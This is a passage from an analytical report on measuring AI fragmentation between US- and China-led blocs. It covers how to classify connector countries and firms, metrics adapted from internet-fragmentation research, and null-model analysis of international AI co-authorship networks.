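India signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026, so formal membership places it clearly in one bloc, but its UN votes contradict that placement. Formal membership can also conflict with usage. The largest and fastest-growing groups of users of leading AI systems are in countries including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, according to *Global AI* (Yadav, 2026), while development of those systems remains concentrated in the United States. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, so a bloc map based on signatures would separate some of the largest user populations from the systems they use.

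The Gulf states can't be treated as a single case. Qatar and the UAE have signed both American-led declarations, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) does not list Saudi Arabia as a Pax Silica member. Yadav describes the Gulf's main contributions to AI as state-controlled capital, energy and connections between regions. Grouping countries by chip supply would place the UAE near its American suppliers, but grouping them by energy sales might place it nearer to its customers in Asia.

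Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica and has also been invited to join WAICO. MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, told parliament on 9 September that the government was still considering the invitation. The ministry also argued that comparing such initiatives one to one is not very meaningful, because they serve different purposes. The Philippines is the only other Southeast Asian member of Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founders of WAICO, and Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

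Taiwan has no UN seat and therefore no ideal point. Bean includes it in Pax Silica, while the Elcano Royal Institute lists it as a guest at the launch. Leaving Taiwan out would remove the most important manufacturer from any measurement of chips, so researchers have to place it by judgement and state that they have done so.

### Do connector countries join the blocs or hide a split?

Singapore accounts for 40 of the 100 links in the example. Without it, only 10 of the remaining 60 links, or 17%, would join China to the United States and Britain. Whether those 40 links connect the blocs depends on what passes through Singapore.

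If a laboratory in Singapore learns a technique from Chinese colleagues and uses it in a project with Americans, knowledge has crossed between the blocs. Goods also cross when Chinese components reach the United States inside products from third countries, a pattern that DHL found in ordinary trade. But Singapore might also have one group of engineers who work with American systems and another who work with Chinese ones, and the two groups might never meet. The country would then have strong ties to both blocs without connecting them, and a map of ties between countries would make the blocs look integrated despite the split within Singapore.

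Country totals cannot distinguish these situations. Researchers would need more detailed data from the connector country, for example on whether the same authors publish with both sides or whether products sold to one side contain parts from the other. Timing can also help. If direct sales of a product fall after a new export control, and the connector soon imports more of it from one bloc and exports more of it to the other, the product is probably being rerouted through the connector.

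Even a real bridge may be fragile, because a direct link depends on two governments while a link through Singapore depends on three. The American letter shows how one of them might try to close it. A measurement should therefore report direct and indirect links separately. Otherwise, if ten indirect links replaced ten direct ones, the total would not change.

### Firms in more than one bloc

Companies are often harder to sort than countries. Manus, the AI firm that China stopped Meta from buying, began in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. The purchase would have counted as a link between the United States and Singapore if firms were sorted by headquarters, or between the United States and China if they were sorted by origin. Beijing's intervention shows that it still claimed a say over the company. Data centres are also hard to sort. Yurieva gives the example of a very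 large AI campus in Sines, Portugal, which the American company Microsoft and the British company Nscale are building. Its computing power is European by location but not by ownership.

The right rule depends on the question. Headquarters and ownership matter most in determining which government could order a company to cut off its customers. The location of data centres shows whose territory and electricity the computing depends on. Where staff work is usually more informative for studying the spread of knowledge. A company with its headquarters in Singapore and 60% of its researchers in China could count as 60% Chinese in a study of research and as Singaporean in a study of corporate control. Researchers should publish both versions where they differ, because a company that moves its legal headquarters can appear to change blocs even though its staff stay where they are.

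### Reporting several groupings

The grouping can change the direction of a trend as well as its level. Suppose that links between China and Singapore in the example fall from 30 to 15 and nothing else changes, leaving 85 links in total. If Singapore is in the American bloc, the lost links are cross-bloc, so the cross-bloc share falls from 40% to 29%, which looks like fragmentation. If Singapore is in China's bloc, the lost links are internal, so the cross-bloc share rises from 20% to 24%, which looks like integration.

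A sound report would start with the direct tie between the United States and China, because measuring it does not require assigning other countries to blocs. It would then give results for a narrow American bloc, a broad one, and a version with countries such as Singapore and India as a third group. UN votes could provide a further check. Membership should stay fixed over the period, since moving a country to another bloc would change the figures even if its ties stayed the same. If the trend runs in the same direction in every version, the choice of blocs is not producing it. If the direction varies, the report should name the countries responsible and publish the links for each pair of countries, so that readers who disagree with a country's placement can move it and recalculate.

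## What can studies of internet fragmentation contribute?

Researchers can sort records of joint papers and chip sales by country, but they have to test where a chatbot is available, because a failed attempt to open one usually leaves no public record. Internet researchers have run tests of this kind for years, partly because many people feared that the internet would break into national networks. The fear grew after 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance led many governments to consider keeping data inside their borders. Researchers can adapt several of the resulting methods to AI, although some rely on features that AI doesn't have.

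### Technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation

Engineers, companies and campaigners have long used "internet fragmentation" to mean different things. *Internet Fragmentation*, a World Economic Forum paper (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), was meant to give them a common vocabulary. It sorts 28 examples into three groups. The scheme predates today's AI models, but each group has a plausible counterpart in AI.

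| Form | On the internet | Possible counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Faults or incompatible systems stop devices from exchanging data | A model tuned for one company's chips runs badly on another's |
| Governmental | States block websites or require companies to store data locally | A government bans a foreign chatbot or limits a model to its own citizens |
| Commercial | Companies block users in some countries or lock them into closed platforms | A developer refuses customers from some countries |

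The three forms overlap. If a developer closes its service in a country because it expects its own government to order this anyway, it is making a commercial decision for a political reason. Drake and colleagues discuss the forms separately, mainly for convenience.

They also recommend asking whether each example exists yet, whether anyone intended it, how much activity it affects, and whether it is good or bad. Intention matters because engineers may be able to fix an accidental incompatibility by coordinating, while a deliberate restriction may need negotiation between governments. The White House order that limited Anthropic's most capable models to Americans was clearly deliberate, but software that works best on one company's chips may divide users without anyone having planned it.

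Whether fragmentation is good or bad depends partly on who is judging. People install firewalls to cut themselves off from unwanted traffic, and few would call that harmful. The economist Eli Noam, whom Drake and colleagues quote, welcomes a "federated" internet of different systems, with cloud companies and other intermediaries providing bridges between them. In AI, such a bridge might be software that lets a customer switch easily between American and Chinese models. A measurement should therefore report how separate the blocs are without treating a higher score as worse.

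### Islands and peninsulas

A typology helps sort barriers, but it can't show how much of a network people can still reach. *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core* (Baltra, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) defines the internet's "core" in a way that anyone can test. Every device connected directly to the internet has a numerical address. The core is the set of active public addresses that can exchange connections with more than half of the others, with either side able to start the connection.

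Two separate groups can't both contain more than half of the addresses, so there can be only one core, and nobody needs an official body to identify it. There would be no core if the network broke into pieces and none of them had a majority. The United States has about 21% of active addresses under IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, and China has about 17%. Either country could leave, but it would have too few addresses to form the core on its own. A coalition with more than half of the addresses could expel another country.

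Baltra and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of trouble:

- In an outage, the computers are off.
- An island is a group of computers that can reach each other but not the core.
- A peninsula can reach some parts of the core directly but not others, though a detour through a third network might work.

Their software finds peninsulas by comparing what observers in different places can reach at about the same time. If some observers can reach a group of addresses and others can't, the group is on a peninsula. Islands are harder to find because they look like outages from outside, so the software detects only islands that contain an observer. That observer is still running but finds at least half of the network unreachable.

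Six observers tested about five million groups of addresses every 11 minutes. In late 2017, peninsulas and outages each took up roughly 0.075% of the observed time. Most peninsulas were brief, but the longest-lasting 7% accounted for 90% of total peninsula time. One persistent case comes from a commercial dispute between two American network companies, Hurricane Electric and Cogent. Their customers could not reach each other over IPv6, the newer address system, in 2009, and the problem continued into 2025.

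Researchers could run a similar test for AI by placing observers in many countries and having them regularly try the same list of services. Suppose blocs A and B have two services each, and the observers get these results:

| Observer's location | Service A1 | Service A2 | Service B1 | Service B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloc A | Works | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Bloc B | Blocked | Blocked | Works | Works |
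| Third country | Works | Works | Works | Works |

Everyone can reach B1, while the other three services resemble peninsulas, since only some users can reach them. Users in A can reach half of B's services, but users in B can reach none of A's. Users in the third country can reach all four services, so a company there might resell access to users in either bloc, much as internet traffic can take an indirect route.

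The observers should also record which step failed. If the connection never opens, a government may be blocking it or the network may be faulty. If the service rejects the user's phone number, the cause is more likely to be the developer's own terms. Researchers should count the days that a service is unavailable rather than the number of interruptions, because a few long partial outages, known as peninsulas, made up most of the lost time on the internet.

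Some apparent barriers will come from the test itself. A monitoring system called DNSmon had reported persistent failures when its observers used IPv6 to contact the servers at the top of the internet's naming system. Baltra and colleagues removed 388 observers that could not reach any of these servers over IPv6, and most of the failures disappeared. Most or all of China also seemed to drop off the internet eight times in 2017. The researchers found no public reports of trouble and concluded that China had probably stopped answering simple test messages called pings while web traffic continued. An AI study would need to guard against such false signals, for example by testing each service from several connections and through both its website and its programming interface.

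APNIC's *Understanding partial reachability in the Internet core* (2026), a shorter account of the research, treats partial access as an ordinary feature of the internet. Some gaps in access to AI are also normal, because new services often launch in a few countries first. A study should therefore compare the gaps between blocs with the gaps within them.

### Comparing what countries block

Reachability tests show whether a service works, but two countries may allow the same service and forbid different uses of it. *Website Blocking as a Proxy of Policy Alignment* (Merrill and Weber, 2021) studies this kind of difference by comparing the websites that countries block. It uses measurements that the ICLab project collected in 55 countries between January 2017 and September 2018.

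The first comparison counted the exact web pages that two countries both blocked. Even countries that blocked heavily had no more than five pages in common, and most pairs had none. The second compared whole websites, so that two different Facebook pages would count as a match, but it found little more overlap. The data contained 121 blocking events for Turkey and 340 for Russia, but the two countries had only 23 sites in common, or two according to a later passage of the paper.

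The third attempt compared subjects instead of sites. Merrill and Weber assigned each blocked site to a category, such as news or gambling, and calculated what percentage of a country's blocked sites fell into each. They then compared countries using cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' shares for category i. The score is 1 if the countries have the same mix of categories and 0 if they share no categories. Suppose news makes up 80% of one country's blocked sites and gambling 20%, while the other has the reverse. The top of the formula is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the bottom is 0.68, so the similarity is 0.47.

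With this method, Turkey and Russia scored 76% and India and South Korea 20%. Pairs of EU countries averaged 0.97, against 0.89 for pairs with one EU member and one non-member. The difference was almost the same for NATO, at 0.97 against 0.90. Many countries belong to both organisations, so we can't tell from these figures which membership matters, or whether similar countries tend to join the same organisations.

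The EU result may also come from how ICLab measures blocking. ICLab can't always distinguish a government's blocking from a website's own decision to refuse visitors, and some sites refuse anyone who uses the kind of privacy software ICLab used for its tests. If a government blocks very little, these refusals could make up most of the blocking recorded in its country. Several such countries would then look alike even without a common policy.

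The score does not account for how much a country blocks, which allows comparisons between light and heavy censors but can also mislead. ICLab recorded only 47 blocked sites in China, compared with 519 in India. Merrill and Weber suggest that the test lists may have missed sites that China blocks, or that China focuses its censorship on content inside apps. They found that China's blocking pattern was close to Hong Kong's but unlike those of its partners in the Belt and Road investment programme. This is surprising if China exports its model of internet control, but a pattern based on 47 sites is weak evidence.

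To adapt the method to AI, researchers could ask the leading models in each bloc the same questions and sort the refused ones by topic. They could also compare the uses of AI that each country's law forbids, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. A list of banned products would probably have the same problem as the lists of banned web pages in the failed attempts. If country A bans only country B's chatbot and B bans only A's, the lists have no product in common, so exact matching gives a similarity of 0. Sorting by category gives 1, because both countries ban foreign chatbots, even though neither uses the other's chatbot.

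Blocking similarity measures divergence, not fragmentation. It can show that two blocs have similar rules, but researchers also need a reachability test to find out whether those rules keep the blocs apart. They should report the number of refusals or bans beside the similarity score, since a model that refuses ten questions and one that refuses a thousand could refuse the same mix of topics.

### Global and regional providers

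Even where a service is available, people may not use it. In *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, Habib, Ruth and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) measured what websites rely on. They took the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries in May 2023 and identified the companies that delivered them to users. They repeated this two years later.

Earlier studies often reported the share of the largest five or ten companies, which can hide important differences. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, the top five companies host 59% of popular sites. But the top two have 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, against 33% and 12% in Hong Kong. Habib and colleagues replace the top-five share with a centralisation score:

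centralisation = Σ(aᵢ / C)² − 1 / C

Here aᵢ is the number of sites that company i hosts and C is the total number of sites. The score measures how far the market is from one in which every site has its own host. If one company hosts six of ten sites and four others host one each, the score is 0.36 + 0.04 − 0.10, or 0.30. Apart from the small final correction, the score is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. Azerbaijan scores 0.174 and Hong Kong 0.118.

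Thailand has the highest centralisation score, 0.355, because the American company Cloudflare serves 60% of its popular sites. Iran has the lowest, 0.041. A country with a low score can still depend on foreign companies. Turkmenistan has the second-lowest score, yet local companies host only 4% of its popular sites and Russian ones host 33%. "Insularity", the share of a country's popular sites that domestic companies host, captures this dependence. It is 92% in the United States, 65% in Iran and 51% in Russia, and averages 3% in Africa.

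Insularity also varies by layer. Russia hosts about half of its popular sites itself, but almost all of them depend on seven large global certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity so that browsers can connect to it securely. Russia tried to create its own authority in 2022, but the major browsers never accepted it. AI could show the same pattern. If an American data centre runs a Chinese open-weight model for American customers, the computing is domestic and the model is foreign.

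A bloc's insularity would be the share of its AI use that relies on its own models. In the earlier example of two blocs whose buyers prefer home suppliers, insularity would be 90% for A and 60% for B. Like the cross-bloc share, these figures need a baseline that accounts for the blocs' sizes.

The remaining measure, the endemicity ratio, describes how evenly a company is used across countries. It is calculated from the percentage of each country's popular sites that use the company. Usage, U, is the sum of these percentages. Endemicity, E, is the sum of the gaps between each country's percentage and the highest one. The ratio is E / (U + E), where 0 means equal use everywhere and values near 1 mean that use is concentrated in a few countries.

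The same calculation works for the share of people who use an AI model. Here are two invented models in four countries:

| | Use in the four countries (%) | U | E | Endemicity ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global model | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional model | 60, 5, 5, 0 | 70 | 0 + 55 + 55 + 60 = 170 | 170 / 240 = 0.71 |

The ratio equals 1 − (average use / maximum use), with every country given the same weight whatever its population. This makes it much more sensitive to unusual popularity in one country than to a ban. Suppose 40% of people use a model in each of 150 countries. If one country then bans it completely, the ratio rises from 0 to just 0.007, even if that country is China. But if use instead doubles to 80% in the developer's home country and stays at 40% elsewhere, the ratio rises to about 0.5, although nobody has lost access.

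The ratio also doesn't account for which bloc each country belongs to. A model with usage of 60, 60, 0 and 0 in four countries has a ratio of 0.5 whether the two countries that use it are in the same bloc, in which case no use crosses between blocs, or in different blocs, in which case its users are split equally between them. Researchers should therefore use the ratio to find regional models and then check which countries use them.

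In an article for the Internet Society, the team behind these measures encourages others to adapt them to different parts of the web. The main obstacle to adapting them to AI would be finding comparable data. The study covers 150 countries but not mainland China, because its lists of popular sites come from users of Google's Chrome browser and leave out countries with too little data. Usage figures from a single AI company would probably have similar gaps, and the largest could be in the rival bloc.

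### What does not carry over to AI

The internet is one network whose parts must exchange data to work. Common protocols, the rules for exchanging data, make failure easy to observe because a message either arrives or doesn't. AI has no single network that must stay connected. If a country with its own chips, data centres and models lost all contact with foreign AI, its chatbots could keep answering questions. The harm might appear only gradually, as weaker models, higher prices or duplicated research, and connection tests would not detect it.

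Even when a request succeeds, the user may get an older model, a slower service or a more heavily filtered answer than users elsewhere. A test of AI access would therefore have to compare the answers as well as record whether one arrived. A failed request doesn't prove that people lack access to an open-weight model, because the developer's website may be blocked in a country where thousands of people already run copies.

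The majority rule doesn't transfer well either, because AI has no unit as uniform as an internet address. In the example with four services, users in B can reach only two, so B would count as an island under the rule. If a third company in B launched a service, B's users could reach three out of five and B would stop being an island, although no barrier had been removed. Weighting by investment wouldn't help, because the United States attracts so much of the world's private AI investment that it would count as the core by itself, however few links it had with anyone else.

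Internet researchers also have a clearer baseline. Drake and colleagues measure fragmentation against the original vision of the internet, in which any device could exchange data with any other that accepted it. AI never had an agreed vision like this, and many developers have always restricted access to their models. AI researchers therefore have to calculate a baseline with a null model.

Internet tests remain useful for AI services that people reach online, because blocking the connection also blocks the service. They could become more useful if AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, came to rely on common protocols to work together. Researchers could then observe when agents from different blocs fail to work together, much as they observe lost messages now.

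### Can politics be separated from preference, language and price?

People may avoid a foreign model because their government blocks it, or because it is expensive, weak in their language or simply worse. Drake and colleagues treat differences in language, culture and social preference as ordinary variety, not as fragmentation. The observed-to-expected ratio includes a shortfall from any cause, so researchers have to work out how much of it is political.

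The hosting data show how hard this is. Czech companies host 26% of Slovakia's popular sites, but Habib and colleagues can't tell whether Slovak websites choose Czech hosts or Slovaks visit Czech websites. Iranian companies host just over 20% of Afghanistan's popular sites, and language seems to explain a lot of this. About 31% of Afghanistan's popular sites are in Persian, and 61% of those are hosted in Iran, so Persian sites hosted in Iran make up about 19% of the total. Almost all of Iran's share therefore comes from sites in a language spoken in both countries.

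Politics looks more important in the former Soviet Union. Russian companies host 21% of popular sites in Kazakhstan and 18% in Belarus, but only 5% in Estonia, 3% in Lithuania and 2% in Ukraine. All five countries were once under Soviet rule, so their shared history alone can't explain the difference. Political relations with Russia are an obvious candidate, especially as the data come from the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But good local alternatives may matter too, since a single company hosts 22% of Lithuania's popular sites.

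Changes over time provide better evidence, if researchers can find a suitable comparison. Suppose a country bans a foreign model and the share of people using it falls from 20% to 8%. In a similar country without a ban, use falls from 20% to 15% over the same period because a better rival has appeared. The ban's estimated effect is the difference between the 12-point and 5-point declines, or 7 percentage points. This assumes that use would have fallen equally in both countries without the ban.

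Suppliers' shares can also change without any customer switching supplier. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Russia's popular sites with Russian hosts rose from 50% to 56%. That could be a response to sanctions, but only 40% of the sites on either year's list of popular sites were on both. Russians may have moved to different websites, or the websites may have moved to different hosts. Repeating the calculation for sites on both lists would help to separate the two. An AI study could do the same by following a fixed group of customers.

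To separate the effect of language from that of politics, researchers could compare people who speak the same language in countries with different politics, such as Chinese speakers in Singapore and Taiwan. The effect of price is easier to rule out for open-weight models that are free to download everywhere, although the cost of running them still varies.

A study could then publish two baselines, one based only on the blocs' sizes and one that also adjusts for language and price. Suppose the first baseline is 200 links between the blocs, the second is 140, and researchers observe 70. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.35 with the first baseline and 0.5 with the second. Language and price account for 60 of the 130 missing links, leaving 70 that politics might explain.

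Those 70 links would still be only a rough estimate of the effect of politics. The number would include the effects of anything the study left out, such as differences in quality, and would omit political causes that work through price, such as subsidies for domestic models or tariffs on foreign chips. Even a buyer's preference may be partly political. A company that chooses a domestic model because it fears a future ban has made a free market choice, but it might have chosen differently if the two governments were on better terms.

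## How can a co-authorship network reveal a split?

Joint research leaves a public record because each paper lists its authors, their institutions and its date. A co-authorship network uses these records to show countries as points and joint papers as links between them.

Luca Gallo, Riccardo Di Clemente and Balázs Lengyel applied this method to three decades of AI research in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, posted in April 2026. Their study shows what the method can reveal and how much the answer depends on the baseline.

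### From papers to links

Gallo and colleagues used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work run by a nonprofit. They collected 1,992,760 papers that OpenAlex classes as AI, published between 1990 and 2021, and 1,239,696 papers from other fields that cite the AI papers, published up to 2023.

The next step is to assign each author a country. OpenAlex extracts the address an author gives on the paper and works out the country from it, as *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains. This shows where people work rather than their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. An author with posts in both Beijing and Boston can create a link between China and the United States without a co-author.

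Many records have no usable address. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that OpenAlex had no country for 64% of works from 2000 and 61% of those from 2005. The gaps vary a lot with the type of paper. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* gives a country for only 56% of all papers, but for 95% of those on the shortest paths from research funded by the US National Science Foundation to a patent. Gallo and colleagues left out AI papers with no location. Leaving out such papers does little harm if the gaps are random, but it distorts the network if addresses from some countries are missing more often.

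Researchers then have to decide how much weight to give a paper with many authors. Under full counting, every pair of countries on a paper gets one link. A paper by authors in ten countries therefore creates 45 links, as many as 45 papers by two countries each. Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck (2016), in *Constructing bibliometric networks*, recommend fractional counting for many purposes. The two methods count the links between countries i and j like this:

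full counting = Σ aᵢₖ × aⱼₖ

fractional counting = Σ (aᵢₖ × aⱼₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

Here aᵢₖ is 1 if country i has an author on paper k and 0 if it doesn't, and nₖ is the number of countries on the paper. Each of the 45 links now has a weight of 1/9. Every country gets a total of 1 from the paper, the same as it would get from a paper with one foreign partner.

The choice between full and fractional counting can determine whether a network shows national divisions. Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues mapped collaboration among 750 universities using 1.28 million papers from 2014. Papers with more than 20 universities made up 0.05% of the papers but produced 62% of the links under full counting. The resulting map put most universities in one large group with little sign of national borders. With fractional counting, the universities separated largely by country. A reply, *Full and Fractional Counting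 in Bibliometric Networks* (2016), notes that their formula is only one of several ways to divide the credit.

Gallo and colleagues use full counting, which weights each link by the number of joint papers. Repeating their analysis with fractional counting would show whether a few very large collaborations affect the results.

They built a separate network for each year to follow changes over time. They also built yearly citation networks, and added up the citations in both directions between each pair of countries to measure what they call knowledge exchange.

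### How collaboration can grow and weaken at once

The number of joint papers is a poor guide to how close two countries are. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but the 198 were about 5% of Italy's international collaborations, while the 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's.

Growth can mislead in the same way. Suppose every paper is a collaboration between two universities, in the same country or in different ones.

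| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Places on papers | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Places filled by American universities | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Places filled by Chinese universities | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected US–China papers | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Actual US–China papers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In Year 1, Chinese universities fill an eighth of all places. If American universities chose partners without regard to country, an eighth of their 10,000 partners would be Chinese, which gives 1,250 papers. By Year 10 the Chinese share has doubled to a quarter and American universities have 40,000 partners, so the expected number is 10,000. In general:

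expected links = (country i's total × country j's total) / total for all countries

Joint papers have risen fivefold, but the expected number has risen eightfold. Someone could therefore report closer collaboration by quoting only the number of joint papers, or fragmentation by quoting only the ratio of that number to the expected one.

### A more realistic baseline

The simple formula is common, but it fails in networks where a few members have far more links than the rest. Squartini, Mastrandrea and Garlaschelli (2014, *Unbiased sampling of network ensembles*) applied a version of it to a map of the internet. It gave the two best-connected points a probability of 43.5 of being linked, although a probability cannot exceed 1. International AI research could cause a similar problem because it has two very large countries and many small ones.

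The formula also ignores how many partners each country has. A small country may write hundreds of joint papers with only five or six others, but a model that keeps only its total number of joint papers tends to spread them across nearly the whole network. *Enhanced reconstruction of weighted networks from strengths and degrees* (Mastrandrea, Squartini and colleagues, 2013) addressed this by keeping the number of partners as well. It tested both models on 12 networks, including world trade and lending between Italian banks. Keeping both numbers gave a better fit in ten of them, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The two exceptions were social networks in which almost everyone was linked to everyone else.

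Gallo and colleagues use this second model, called the enhanced configuration model. It produces networks that match, on average, each country's real numbers of partner countries and links, but are otherwise as random as possible.

The model has two probabilities for each pair of countries. The first, p, is the chance that they write any papers together. If they do, r is the chance of adding another paper, and the process repeats until it fails. The chance of exactly w joint papers is therefore:

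P(0) = 1 − p

P(w) = p × r^(w − 1) × (1 − r), if w is at least 1

The average number of papers two countries write together is p / (1 − r). If p is 0.5 and r is 0.9, for example, the two countries have an even chance of writing no papers together, and the average is five. Software finds the values of p and r that reproduce every country's average number of partners and links.

Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. For each pair of countries, they then calculated a z-score:

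z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation

The expected number is the average across the 500 networks, and the standard deviation measures how much the number varies between them. A z-score of 2 means the real link is two standard deviations stronger than expected.

Unlike the invented example, this network leaves out papers whose authors all work in one country. If researchers in the United States and China collaborated less with all foreign partners, by the same proportion, the expected number of joint papers would fall along with the actual number, and the z-score might barely change. The method is therefore better at showing which foreign partners a country favours than at detecting an overall decline in its foreign collaboration.

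### Two poles and the countries between them

Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together since 2008 than those in any other two countries. The number of these papers has risen steadily, but the expected number has risen faster. The z-scores for both collaboration and knowledge exchange have fallen since the 2000s, which Gallo and colleagues interpret as the emergence of two poles in AI research.

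The decline began long before the China Initiative of 2018 or the later chip controls, so those policies can't have started it. The reason may be that Chinese research grew faster than its partnerships with Americans, and this would still count as fragmentation.

The two countries also have different sets of close partners. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its average z-score from 2017 to 2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or countries with which it has historical connections, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The 17 include Hong Kong, which the study treats separately from mainland China. The tie between the United States and China was not significant.

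Gallo and colleagues tracked each pair's two z-scores from 2000 to 2021 to look for common patterns. They smoothed the paths over five-year windows and rescaled them to the same range, so that only their shape mattered. They then sorted the paths into four groups using a clustering algorithm called k-means. The algorithm compared paths using dynamic time warping, which can match two similar paths even if one changes earlier or faster than the other.

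| Trend | Collaboration z-score | Knowledge exchange z-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific convergence | Rises | Rises |
| Scientific divergence | Falls | Falls |
| Knowledge integration | Falls | Rises |
| Knowledge divergence | Roughly stable | Falls |

The k-means algorithm returns as many groups as its user requests, so these results don't prove that there are exactly four trends. Rescaling can also put small and large changes in the same group, so Gallo and colleagues separately calculated how far the z-scores of converging pairs had moved.

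They then looked at how the 30 most productive countries had moved relative to the United States and China. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. A large group, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved towards China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both.

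These labels describe the direction in which a country moved, which can be quite different from its position. India moved sharply away from the United States, but the two still had a significant tie in 2017–2021. Some countries are also hard to classify. When Gallo and colleagues compared z-scores in 2000 and 2021, they found that Australia and Spain had moved closer to both poles, yet the clustering put them in the group moving towards China.

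The biggest producers of AI research mostly diverged from one another, including those inside the EU. Britain, Germany, Italy and France had significant ties with less productive neighbours but not with each other. Geopolitical rivalry is unlikely to explain a growing gap between France and Germany. Some of the gap between the United States and China may therefore have the same causes as the gaps between other large research systems. Comparing these gaps would help to show how much of the US-China gap is specific to the two rivals.

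### How much can a z-score show?

Gallo and colleagues describe the shortfall between the United States and China as increasingly significant. This needs careful reading, because the number of links between two large countries varies enormously from one random network to another. The probabilities above give a standard deviation of:

√(p × (1 + r − p)) / (1 − r)

This agrees with the variance that Squartini and colleagues derive for the same model. For two countries with thousands of expected papers, p and r are both very close to 1, and the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. If the model predicts 10,000 joint papers, the standard deviation is also about 10,000.

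The z-score therefore can't fall very far. If two countries wrote no papers together, it would be:

z = −√(p / (1 + r − p))

For a large pair, the z-score is roughly the observed-to-expected ratio minus 1, so the ratios of 0.8 and 0.5 in the invented example would give about −0.2 and −0.5. A complete end to collaboration between the United States and China would give about −1, which is still far from −2, the negative of the threshold for a significant tie.

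Exact probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Gemmetto, Cardillo and Garlaschelli (2017), in *Irreducible network backbones*, show that the chance of at least w joint papers under this model is p × r^(w − 1). They use this formula to find unusually strong links, but it also gives the chance of w or fewer papers, which is 1 − p × r^w. For a large pair, about 39% of random networks would have no more than half the expected number of papers. The real number would be among the lowest 5% only if it were about 5% of the expected number or less. No single year's shortfall would be surprising under the model, so the evidence for a split between the United States and China is the long decline in the z-score.

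The test for strong ties is also demanding, because a large pair needs about three times the expected number of papers to reach a z-score of 2. In Year 10 of the invented example, Chinese universities would have to supply 30,000 of American universities' 40,000 partners. Two very large countries can rarely pass it, which helps explain why the United States and China didn't, and perhaps why the largest European countries didn't either. The totals of 46 and 17 count only countries with exceptionally strong ties and leave out many important partners.

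A z-score also doesn't measure the size of an effect consistently. A large pair with three times the expected number of papers has a z-score of about 2. The small pair with p = 0.5 and r = 0.9 has a z-score of only 1.2 at the same ratio, with 15 papers when the model predicts five. Readers who want to know how much collaboration is missing need the observed and expected numbers. Gallo and colleagues plot both for the United States and China. Publishing them for every pair would make the other results easier to judge.

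Using 500 random networks adds noise. When the standard deviation is as large as the average, the typical error in an average of 500 networks is about 4.5%. An expected number of 10,000 could easily come out as 9,600 or 10,400, so small changes from one year to the next mean little. Mastrandrea and colleagues give a formula for the expected number that avoids this error because it requires no random networks.

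### Do other baselines give the same answer?

Gallo and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other null models. The first accounts for variation in a country's total number of links between the random networks. They used regression to estimate how much of each link's variation comes from the two countries' totals, and based the z-scores on the remaining variation.

The other method, local rewiring, shuffles the real network. It picks two links, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to make A–D and C–B. Repeating this many times produces a random network in which every country keeps exactly its real number of links, though its number of partners can change. Gallo and colleagues generated 1,000 of these networks for each year.

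With both alternatives, the United States and China still moved apart. The results for some other countries changed a lot:

| Countries | Main model | Adjusted for varying totals | Local rewiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Towards US, away from China | Same | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from US | Same | Same |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Towards both | Towards only one |
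| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia | Towards China | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Spain | Towards China | Towards China | Towards neither |

Russia and Saudi Arabia moved away from the United States in the adjusted version, and Hong Kong moved towards the United States instead of China under rewiring.

The most important change under rewiring is that no country moved towards both poles. One figure caption in the supplement lists Canada, France, Italy and Japan as moving towards both, but it is probably a leftover, because it contradicts the text and closely repeats the caption for the adjusted model. Gallo and colleagues argue that countries with growing ties to both poles can soften polarisation, and that the EU is well placed to act as a bridge. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the United States and China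 are moving apart, because it depends on the choice of null model.

They have a good reason to prefer their main model. To avoid bias, the rewiring software accepts a swap with a probability of 1 divided by the product of the two links' weights. If both links represent 1,000 papers, it accepts only one attempt in a million, so the software may hardly shuffle the heaviest links, which matter most for the United States and China. A third method that handles heavy links well would be a useful check, because this problem doesn't prove that the bridge countries are real.

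### Missing papers and missing years

OpenAlex's coverage of China has been unstable. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* that OpenAlex's count of Chinese papers rose to the American level by 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, while two commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, showed steady growth. The difference came from CNKI, a Chinese database that supplied around 60–70% of OpenAlex's papers from China between 2003 and 2011 and almost none by 2016.

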